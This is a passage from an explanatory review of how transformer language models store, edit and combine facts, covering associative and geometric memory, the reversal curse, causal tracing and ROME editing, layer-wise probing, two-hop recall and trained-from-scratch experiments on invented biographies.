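They also analyse how a simplified attention layer learns such facts over time. The layer passes through a stage in which its output depends only on the relation, so any question about someone's mother would produce the same probabilities over common names. Only later would the output also depend on whether the question is about Ada or Carl.

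A consequence that the model stores as a separate association uses as much of this capacity as a premise does. In the earlier example of a million facts with ten million two-hop chains, storing an answer for every chain would take over ten times as many parameters as storing the facts.

### Superposition

When $n$ is larger than $d$, the associations cannot each have a part of the matrix to themselves. Nichani and colleagues describe the memory as a superposition of outer products, which means that all the facts lie on top of one another in the same numbers. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is

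$$W_{ab}=\sum_i v_{i,a}\,u_{i,b},$$

where $v_{i,a}$ is the $a$-th number in the vector $v_i$. With 20,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, every one of the million entries is a sum of 20,000 contributions, and every fact contributes to all million entries. If someone set a random one percent of the entries to zero, each right answer would keep about 99 percent of its score. This is the distributed storage of the 1986 chapter in its simplest form.

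It is tempting to think that facts which share all their weights must somehow be in contact. The algebra shows otherwise. Put both sentences from the running example into one matrix:

$$W=v_{\text{Beth}}u_{\text{Ada}}^\top+v_{\text{Cork}}u_{\text{Beth}}^\top+\ldots$$

Ignoring the terms from other facts, the score for "Cork" when the cue is Ada is

$$v_{\text{Cork}}^\top Wu_{\text{Ada}}=(v_{\text{Cork}}\cdot v_{\text{Beth}})+(u_{\text{Beth}}\cdot u_{\text{Ada}}).$$

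If the vectors are unrelated, both overlaps are close to zero and Cork scores no better than any other town, so storing the two facts in the same million numbers does not link them. But if Ada's cue and Beth's cue had an overlap of 0.3, Cork would score 0.3 even though that answer was never trained. Whether stored facts produce such untrained answers therefore depends largely on whether training leaves the vectors unrelated or makes them overlap.

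### Why Beth does not lead back to Ada

Suppose first that the vectors are unrelated. When Beth is the cue, this matrix returns Cork. It does not return Ada, because the first association has Ada as the cue and Beth as the target. The reverse association would be a different term, $v_{\text{Ada}}u_{\text{Beth}}^\top$, and training on the sentence "Ada's mother is Beth" does not add it.

The weights contain the information needed to get from Beth to Ada, in the sense that multiplying the matrix from the other side, $v_{\text{Beth}}^\top W$, gives Ada's cue plus noise. A programmer with access to the weights could do this, but a forward pass always applies a matrix in the same direction.

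Training on "Ada's mother is Beth" raises the logit of "Beth" for prompts similar to "Ada's mother is" and slightly lowers the logits of all other tokens, including "Ada". So however similar the prompt "Beth is the mother of" may be, the update to the output matrix doesn't help the model complete it with "Ada".

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a simple trained model. Their model is a one-layer transformer in which every name has its own dimension, attention weighs the name and the relation equally, and the vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband". The training data contains only sentences such as "Alice's husband is Bob". In the solution that gradient descent approaches, the model gives all the candidate wives exactly the same score when asked who Bob's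 wife is, so it can only guess.

Their second theorem is more surprising. If the training set also contains statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", the right wife gets the highest score, although no sentence has told the model anything new about who is married to whom. The reason is that gradient descent in this model favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to be low when the matrix has a simple repeated structure. One couple is enough to illustrate it. Let the columns stand for the cues Alice and Bob and the rows for the answers Alice and Bob, and let $x$ be the reverse fact:

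$$\begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{or, with identity statements,}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The nuclear norm of the left matrix is $1+|x|$, so minimizing it leaves the reverse fact at zero. The norm of the right matrix is 2.24 if $x=0$ but only 2 if $x=1$, so filling in the reverse fact makes the matrix simpler by this measure.

The proofs depend on idealised vectors, especially on those for "husband" and "wife" being exact opposites. The recipe also partly worked on a pretrained model with a billion parameters, which answered about half of the reversal questions after fine-tuning with identity statements and almost none without them. So the weights can hold associations in both directions, but training produces one-way recall when nothing in the text favours learning the reverse entry.

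A designer can set a model's weights by hand to store an association in both directions. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) build a feed-forward memory that can supply a subject, relation or answer when given the other two. It uses three hidden neurons for each subject-answer pair, one to return the answer, one the relation and one the subject.

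### One lookup returns Beth, and two return Cork

Multiplying the matrix $W$ by Ada's cue vector gives Beth's target vector, $v_{\text{Beth}}$. To reach Cork, the network needs a second lookup, with Beth as the cue. But $v_{\text{Beth}}$ need not resemble Beth's cue vector, $u_{\text{Beth}}$, and if the two are unrelated, multiplying $W$ by $v_{\text{Beth}}$ returns only noise. An ordinary transformer also cannot send the result back through the layer that produced it. A later layer can do the second lookup if it has its own copy of the fact about Beth's birthplace, stored with $v_{\text{Beth}}$ as the cue.

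Writing out the reasoning solves both problems. When the model writes "Beth", choosing a single token removes the noise from the first lookup. The next forward pass then starts from the first layer, using Beth's usual cue from the embedding table.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, calculate how large a model must be to answer in a single pass. They consider $N$ entities and $R$ relations, each of which links every entity to exactly one other. For direct questions, an efficient design stores the answers in the embeddings. Ada's vector combines the vectors for her mother, her employer and so on, and a small feed-forward layer selects the part that answers the question. The embedding needs only about $R\log N$ dimensions.

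Answering questions that follow $k$ links in one pass requires a far larger network. One solution puts a lookup table of about $N\times R$ neurons in each of $k$ layers, so the network stores every fact $k$ times. The other stores every answer in the embedding in advance. With ten relations, Ada's vector would have to hold 100 answers for two-hop questions, 1,000 for three hops and 10,000 for four. A counting argument shows that these sizes are close to the minimum for very small and very large embeddings, but not for those in between. If the model writes out its reasoning, one layer and an embedding of about $R\log N+k$ dimensions are enough for any number of hops.

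Huang and colleagues describe a related case in which the missing step is a relation. Given "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", a model has to work out that the examples concern nationality and then retrieve Curie's. Their simplified one-layer model reaches nearly perfect accuracy with few examples when training supplies the relation as an intermediate step, but cannot get more than a third of the answers right without that step.

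### Storage in the positions of the vectors

Most of these calculations treat the entities' vectors as given, but in a real model they are also weights that training can change. Ravfogel and colleagues found that training small transformers makes each entity's vector approximately a sum of the vectors of its answers. They then froze the feed-forward layer and gave the entities new vectors built in the same way from different facts. The model answered questions about the new facts correctly without retraining. The feed-forward layer had learned how to select an answer, and the facts were in the embeddings.

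Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, propose a more general alternative to associative memory. They treat a body of facts as a graph, in which each entity is a node and an edge joins two entities that occur together in training. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the learned vector of node $a$. In the simplest associative memory, the score for node $b$ after node $a$ is

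$$\Phi(a)^\top W\,\Phi(b),$$

where the vectors are arbitrary, $W$ holds the edges, and the score is high only if an edge joins $a$ and $b$. In the simplest geometric memory, the score is

$$\Phi(a)\cdot\Phi(b).$$

The positions of the vectors carry all the information, with no separate table of edges. The score for two nodes reflects how close they are in the whole graph, even if they never occurred together. The full definition also covers arrangements in a later layer and information about distant pairs that only a separate probe can read out.

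### The path-star experiment

To show that this makes a difference, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a task that should be extremely hard for an associative memory. In a path-star graph, many separate arms of equal length run from a central root. Given the node at the tip of an arm, the model has to write the path from the root to that tip. Most of the path is easy, because after the first step each node has only one possible successor. The first node after the root is hard, because to identify it by lookups the model must trace the arm back from the tip to the root, node by node, before it writes anything.

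Their largest graphs had up to 50,000 nodes and 10,000 arms. They trained transformers from scratch on all the edges, each in both directions, and on the complete paths for 75 percent of the arms. They tested the models on the remaining arms, whose edges had appeared in training only one at a time. In the strictest version, they applied the loss on paths only to the first node. The models still predicted the right first node on the held-out arms, with accuracy as high as 100 percent on some graphs. A random guess among 10,000 arms would be right once in 10,000 tries. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also succeeded.

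This is hard to explain as a chain of lookups. Learning to compose six or ten steps usually requires help, such as shorter examples or training on the intermediate answers, because a model that has learned only part of the procedure does no better than one that has learned none of it. The experiment provided no such help. All arms had the same length, no test arm shared an edge with a training arm, and the model received no training signal from the intermediate nodes. When the experimenters froze the token embeddings at random values and trained the rest of the network, the model failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

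The learned vectors suggest a simpler method. Nodes on the same arm had moved close together, so the vector for the tip of an arm was more similar to the vector for that arm's first node than to those for the first nodes of other arms. The model can therefore compare the tip with the root's neighbours and choose the closest match, which replaces a chain of up to ten lookups with one comparison. This works even for an arm whose full path never appeared in training, because the edges alone were enough to pull its nodes together. The clusters also formed in models trained only on edges.

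The transformers struggled on the large graphs when they were trained on edges in only the forward direction rather than both, which fits the one-way recall of an ordinary matrix. On smaller graphs, a geometry formed even from edges in one direction. The training data was also repeated far more than ordinary text is, and accuracy improved only after about two thousand passes.

### How local links produce a global arrangement

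Training presents edges one at a time, so it gives no direct information about distant nodes. The proposed explanation is spectral bias, a tendency of training to favour certain components of the graph. For example, suppose a graph consists of two chains, Ada–Beth–Cork and Carl–Dora–Derry, where each dash is an edge. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of nodes joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. Any such matrix is a sum of terms $\lambda xx^\top$, where $x$ is an eigenvector and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue.

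For the first chain, the term with the largest eigenvalue has $\lambda=\sqrt2$ and $x=(0.5,\,0.71,\,0.5)$. It contributes $\sqrt2\times0.5\times0.5\approx0.35$ to the entry for Ada and Cork. Another term has $\lambda=-\sqrt2$ and $x=(0.5,\,-0.71,\,0.5)$, and contributes −0.35, so the two cancel and the complete matrix has a 0 there. A model that kept only the largest term for each chain would score the pairs as follows:

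| Pair | Exact table of edges | Largest terms only |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Beth | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ada and Cork | 0 | 0.35 |
| Ada and Derry | 0 | 0 |

The approximation records the stored fact less exactly, but it also connects a pair that no edge joins. It contains information about distant pairs because it leaves out the terms that would have cancelled that information.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this kind of selection in a two-layer model that has only an embedding table, which it also uses to produce its output. The model has no middle matrix to store a list of edges, and it resembles Node2Vec, an established method for turning graphs into vectors. It had 100 dimensions, far more than there were nodes, and nothing else in the setup pushed it to simplify. It still used mainly the top few components, and it arranged the nodes of a cycle in two dimensions. The lower components faded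 during training until the updates shrank to almost nothing. They give a partial proof and leave the full analysis open.

### What remains unexplained

The two-layer model shows how geometric storage can arise when associative storage is impossible. But a transformer can use either, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found no satisfying explanation for why it would use geometric storage instead of associative storage.

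Pressure from the path-finding task cannot explain why the models learn the geometry, since it also appears after training on edges alone. Limited capacity does not explain it either, because the models had enough parameters to list all the edges, and small versions with frozen embeddings did learn such lists. The geometry is also not easier to find. On tiny graphs, a wide network could store the edges associatively in two steps of gradient descent, while the geometry took about a hundred. Compactness is a weak explanation too, since for sparse graphs like these the list of edges is at most about twice as large as the geometric description.

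The preference for geometric storage has exceptions. On a small cycle, a network that started with large random embeddings and a low learning rate stored the edges associatively. Raising the learning rate or strengthening weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, made the result more geometric. The transformers' arrangements were also less orderly than those of the two-layer model, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two forms of storage.

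The evidence for this kind of reasoning is so far limited to symbolic tasks, on a few types of graph and with small or medium-sized models. Every node was a single token, whereas names in ordinary text often consist of several tokens and the same relation can be worded in many ways. The path-star graph also has only one kind of link. The model had practised the path-finding task on thousands of other arms, so the experiment shows that it could apply a trained skill to new combinations of facts, but not that a model would notice those combinations without being asked.

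### What each account predicts

If Ada's and Beth's vectors are unrelated, a model trained on the two sentences should do no better than chance on the reverse question, or on the two-hop question when it has to answer in one forward pass. Adding sentences in the reverse order to the training data should let it answer the reverse question, and a second lookup in a later layer, or written reasoning, should let it answer the two-hop question. More parameters would let the model store more facts but wouldn't help it combine them. Direct recall should be exact until the memory is full.

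In a purely geometric memory, by contrast, Beth should lead back to Ada as easily as Ada leads to Beth, because in its simplest form the score is symmetric, with $\Phi(a)\cdot\Phi(b)$ equal to $\Phi(b)\cdot\Phi(a)$. The large path-star models needed reverse edges, which suggests that real transformers do not reach this ideal. A geometric memory should also make Cork a likely place for Ada before any text connects them. This effect should be strongest for entities with many interlinked facts, because two isolated facts give training little structure to arrange.

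Closeness between vectors also doesn't specify how two things are related. If Ada's vector is near Cork's, that favours "Cork" as the answer to "Where was Ada's mother born?", but it equally favours "Cork" as the answer to "Where was Ada born?", which may be wrong. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that geometric storage is approximate and may produce associations that don't exist. To use closeness to answer two-hop questions correctly, the model still needs a way to distinguish relations, such as the selecting layer in Ravfogel and colleagues' model.

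We cannot tell from a model's answer, right or wrong, which mechanism produced it, because a deep network could combine both kinds of memory and nobody has a general method for separating them.

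## Looking inside trained models: where facts sit and what each layer adds

Researchers can also look inside a trained model by recording the vectors that each layer computes, changing a vector or a weight, and running the same prompt again. If changing one component makes the model complete "Ada's mother is" with a name other than "Beth" but leaves unrelated answers the same, that component has some influence over the fact. Most of these experiments use ordinary facts and pretrained models, so they can test whether real models store facts in anything like the way the mathematical models do.

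### Feed-forward layers as memories

Researchers first looked for stored facts in the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. Each neuron has a key, which detects a pattern, and a value, which is its output. They picked ten keys at random from each layer, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students what those texts had in common.

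The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial. For instance, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, the patterns were more often about meaning. One key in the last layer responded to passages that shared no particular wording but were all about television shows.

To find out what the values contribute, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the output matrix, which gives a ranking of tokens. They checked whether the top token matched the next token in the training example that activated the corresponding key most strongly. The two matched for up to 3.5 percent of neurons in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance, and for almost none in the lower layers. Some neurons therefore link a context directly to its continuation, but most do not, or not in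 a way this test can detect.

The patterns were also much broader than facts, and a prediction rarely came from just one of them. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token differed from every individual neuron's top token. If a layer like this stores "Ada's mother is Beth", it probably does so through many neurons acting together. Researchers still use the key-value reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, gives the same equation and presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it.

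In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They gave models sentences with a blank to fill and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the right word. Suppressing the highest-scoring neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, made the model express the fact less strongly, and amplifying them had the opposite effect. They tried updating and erasing facts through these neurons only in preliminary case studies, and left open whether a model could reason with facts stored this way.

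### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) starts from the vectors instead of the neurons. Its method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the vector at every position and layer.
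2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the corrupted run to the restored run measures how much that one vector matters. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

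Most of the effect at the subject's last token came from the feed-forward layers. Restoring their output there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt. Since information in these models never moves from right to left, the vector at "Needle" cannot depend on the words after it. A model that retrieves facts there must therefore retrieve them before it has any information about which one will complete the prompt.

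To test this account, they changed facts by changing weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The cue $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random texts that end with the name. To get the target $v_*$, they search for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" while leaving its continuations of "The Space Needle is a" as they were. They then replace the matrix $W$ with

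$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the memory now returns the new answer. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how much other cues overlap. If they did not overlap and were equally strong, the update would be an outer product of the error and the cue, the same form as a gradient step. When they overlap, $C^{-1}$ shifts the update away from directions that many other cues share, which limits the damage to other facts.

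On 7,500 invented falsehoods, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when the prompt was paraphrased. For similar subjects, whose facts should have stayed the same, the true answer was more probable 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Editing through knowledge neurons had little effect: the new answer was more probable in 28.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.2 percent with no edit.

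The edits worked in only one direction. To change both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", the researchers had to make two edits, as one would expect from a matrix that the forward pass always applies the same way. (Whether the consequences of an edited fact change along with it is a separate question.)

Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the facts were stored there.

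### Edits also work where tracing finds little

That comparison averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the result held for individual facts. If tracing places one fact around layer 5 and another around layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. ROME edits at layer 6 still achieved 99 percent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer they tested except the last achieved over 96 percent. The correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13,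 and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

Nearly all edits outside the last layer succeeded, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. That is also a problem for anyone who treats a successful edit as evidence of where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and edit success with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They did find a connection when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and then training the model to give the true answer despite it. Even then, choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by its tracing result.

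This is less puzzling because the residual stream is a sum, so a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh what the others supply, wherever the original fact sits. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, success at layer 6 is weak evidence of where training put the fact. Tracing also measures vectors, not weights, so it finds where information passes through, which may not be where the model stores it.

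These results weaken Budding's use of ROME as evidence for tacit knowledge. Davies's test requires a single inner component to be responsible for all the answers that depend on a fact. An edit that carries over to paraphrases shows that one matrix can control all those answers after the edit, but not that a single component was responsible for them before.

### Does a fact have a fixed location?

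Where a model stores a fact seems, for some facts, to depend on the question. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) tests the assumption that each fact has its own fixed set of knowledge neurons. Statistical tests and editing experiments both indicate that some facts have no such set. The paper proposes that the neurons correspond to queries instead of facts, and that a full account must include attention, which earlier searches for knowledge neurons left out.

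*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier research that found several subsets of neurons, each able to express the same fact on its own. Suppressing one subset might then leave the fact intact. The paper also notes that a model's accuracy varies greatly with the wording of a question, so a search that uses only one wording may pick out the wrong neurons. The paper recommends using several wordings in several languages.

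So facts are only partly distributed. No single neuron holds a fact, since hundreds are active in each layer at once and different subsets can have the same effect. But not every fact is spread evenly over the whole network, because suppressing a few chosen neurons weakens one fact in particular, and restoring a single vector can recover nearly half of a lost answer. This is compatible with superposition, since thousands of facts can share every number in one matrix while depending little on the matrices in other layers. In the running example, most likely many neurons across several layers contribute to "Beth", with some redundancy, and differently worded questions rely on partly different neurons.

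### What different layers represent

Layers also differ in the kind of information they carry, though nobody assigns them these roles. All the blocks have the same design, and the training loss depends only on the final prediction. But each layer has to work with what earlier layers have produced, and the model can hardly represent how a church and an organ are related before it has represented each of them.

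The usual tool for studying this is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of a text from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations at that layer contain information about the property. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained probes on every layer of two Llama models. In the smaller one, which has 3 billion parameters and 28 layers, accuracy peaked at different depths for different tasks:

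| What the probe predicts | Example | Layers where accuracy peaks |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one item | "An apple": is it edible? | 2–7 |
| A relation between two items | "A church and organ": are they related? | 8–12 |
| A valid analogy among four items | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 |

Some of these tests were quite strict. In one, Bogdan trained the probe to predict whether herbivores would eat a food and then tested it on carnivores, or the reverse. In the harder analogy test, the invalid version was "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Each half contains a related pair, so only comparing the halves reveals the mismatch. The gap between relations and analogies was small, though, and a few grammar tests gave inconsistent results. Past and future tense peaked at layers 3 to 5, as the simple picture predicts, but the difference between simple and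 perfect tenses became clearer until layer 14 and then stayed clear.

Deep layers can evidently carry simple facts about distant text as well as abstract information. Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after each text and applied the probes to the last word of the filler. The probes could still detect whether two items at the start were related, but in deeper layers than before.

The larger model, with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, progressed less steadily. Accuracy for relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. In the second half of the network, one attention layer's output would represent a relation strongly and the next layer's weakly, and the strong layers were largely the same across experiments. Bogdan suggests that large models may contain two hierarchies, one for local phrases and another for the wider context,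 or that they may revise local representations after processing the context, but he calls these ideas speculative.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe shows only that someone with labelled examples can extract a property from the activations. The model's later layers may not respond to that property. For example, detecting Beth in the vectors for "Where was Ada's mother born?" would not show that the model used that information to find the answer.

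In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a long sequence of words produced by a random walk from square to square. As the sequence went on, the models' vectors for words on neighbouring squares moved closer together, until distances between vectors roughly matched distances on the grid. The prompt never described the grid, so the models built this arrangement from the sequence alone.

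The researchers then asked four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, to name a word that could come next. When the walk was in their own unfinished reply, the models reliably gave a valid neighbour. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The vectors represented the grid about equally well in both cases.

In a harder task, the models saw a few examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy was about 40 percent at best. For rules that move only one square, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would have scored 33 percent. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75 percent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The models had encoded the grid but could not use it, and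 Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert.

They also tested reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models had almost no trouble when the prompt described the grid explicitly. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The experiments show that a model may be unable to use information that researchers can find in its vectors. They do not show that models fail to use structure stored in their weights, because the structure here came from the prompt.

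### A two-hop question, layer by layer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a two-hop question, what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. They identified features inside the model, which are patterns of activity that each stand for a concept, and followed how these affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so combining facts and plain association can both contribute to the same answer.

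In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from the database Wikidata and tested six open models from the Llama and Pythia families. One question is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded any question that a model could answer from a fragment such as "The spouse of Imagine is", since that suggested a shortcut. They then compared the questions that a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it got both facts right separately.

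To read the vectors, they used Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from the original prompt into a different prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity. If the vector at "Imagine" makes the model write about John Lennon, that vector contains the bridge. They found the bridge at this position in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly, and almost always in early layers. The answer appeared later, at the last position of the prompt. In the 80-layer Llama 3 model, when it answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 27 on average and the answer at layer 31. In between, attention carried information from the bridge's position to the last position. When the researchers blocked that connection across seven layers at a time, the answer often changed.

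The failures usually followed the same route but with worse timing. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the bridge first appeared at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 12 when it failed. Information also began to move to the last position earlier in the failures, at around layer 7 instead of layer 10. Attention may therefore have been copying from "Imagine" before the vector there represented Lennon. In two of the six models, however, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

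If the model identifies the bridge, Lennon, only after the layers that can get from Lennon to Ono have already run, it can't use those layers, because the forward pass doesn't go back. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method called back-patching. They record a vector at a later layer, run the same prompt again, insert the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and the researchers don't tell the model what the bridge is.

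At least one such transfer produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions. In those cases, the necessary facts were in the weights, and the model could combine them when its early layers ran a second time. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers counted a success if any combination of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations. They could tell whether one had worked only because they already knew the answer. They do not propose these transfers as a practical method, and say that written reasoning would work far better.

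The result matches the prediction that a second lookup in the same pass needs its own copy of the fact in a later layer. It doesn't explain all the failures, since between a third and two thirds of them persisted after every transfer. In 33 to 65 percent of the failures, depending on the model, Patchscopes extracted the right answer from the last position, although the model then wrote something else. Some of those answers may have come from the extra processing that Patchscopes provides. Others may be another case of information that is present but doesn't affect the output.

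### Which contents a model can report and combine

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a way to separate the contents that a model can use flexibly from the rest. They studied Anthropic's Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it averages over a thousand texts how a small change in the vector at one position $t$ would change the final vectors at that position and later ones:

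$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and then by the output matrix gives a score for each token. High-scoring tokens are the words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. The lens therefore picks out concepts that the model could put into words, including ones it is not about to mention. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of a vector that a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can reconstruct.

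The part of a model's representation inside the J-space is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest.

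Bridges go through the same part. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the one for ants changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the bridge produced the matching new answer in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the bridge took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the bridge direction was not simply another representation of the answer.

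A model can also use one representation to answer several questions. Exchanging France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Such exchanges were less reliable across a larger set of countries, months, animals and numbers, working in only 76 of 192 trials. Most failures occurred when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

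In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked it to do. When they replaced Spanish with French in the J-space, the model named the language as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. All three tasks require information about the language, but only the first two depended on the J-space. A probe for the passage's language would not have revealed this difference.

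Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell close to zero, but performance on multiple-choice tests and sentence classification hardly dropped. Answers to open trivia questions also got much worse, which suggests that direct recall depends at least partly on the J-space. On school mathematics problems, the removal reduced performance far less when the model wrote out its reasoning.

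The lens revealed this kind of content only between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the network. Before that, its output was mostly meaningless, and in the last few layers it showed the next token instead. This roughly fits the division into early layers for words, middle layers for relations and late layers for output, although the lens may miss what earlier layers contain. It also handles only single-token concepts, which excludes many names. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens an incomplete picture of the contents a model can use flexibly.

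Those contents are also limited in number. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the lens detected only about six of the earlier ones at any point, across all layers combined. It detected many more when the words came from a single category, because the model represented the category as a whole, including members it had not yet read. A model may hold millions of facts in its weights, but this evidence suggests that it has very few unrelated items available to combine at any one point in the text. If neither the prompt nor the model's own writing mentions Ada or Beth, we have little reason to expect the model to combine the two sentences about them in a forward pass.

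## Models trained from scratch on invented facts

Biran and colleagues discarded the two-hop questions that their models could answer from part of the question, but they still couldn't check what text those models were trained on. An experimenter who invents all the facts and trains a new model on nothing else can rule out copied answers. She can also change one feature of the text, retrain the model and see what difference it makes. But she has to work with small models, repetitive sentences and facts that are mostly random.

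### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li used this design in 2023 to find out when a model that has memorised a text can answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person from templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and continues with pronouns, as in "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ". Allen-Zhu and Li trained a transformer with 124 million parameters on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

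With one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. When the training text contained five biographies of each person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent. Accuracy was 41 percent with five rewordings in a fixed order, and 70 percent with five reorderings of the same sentences.

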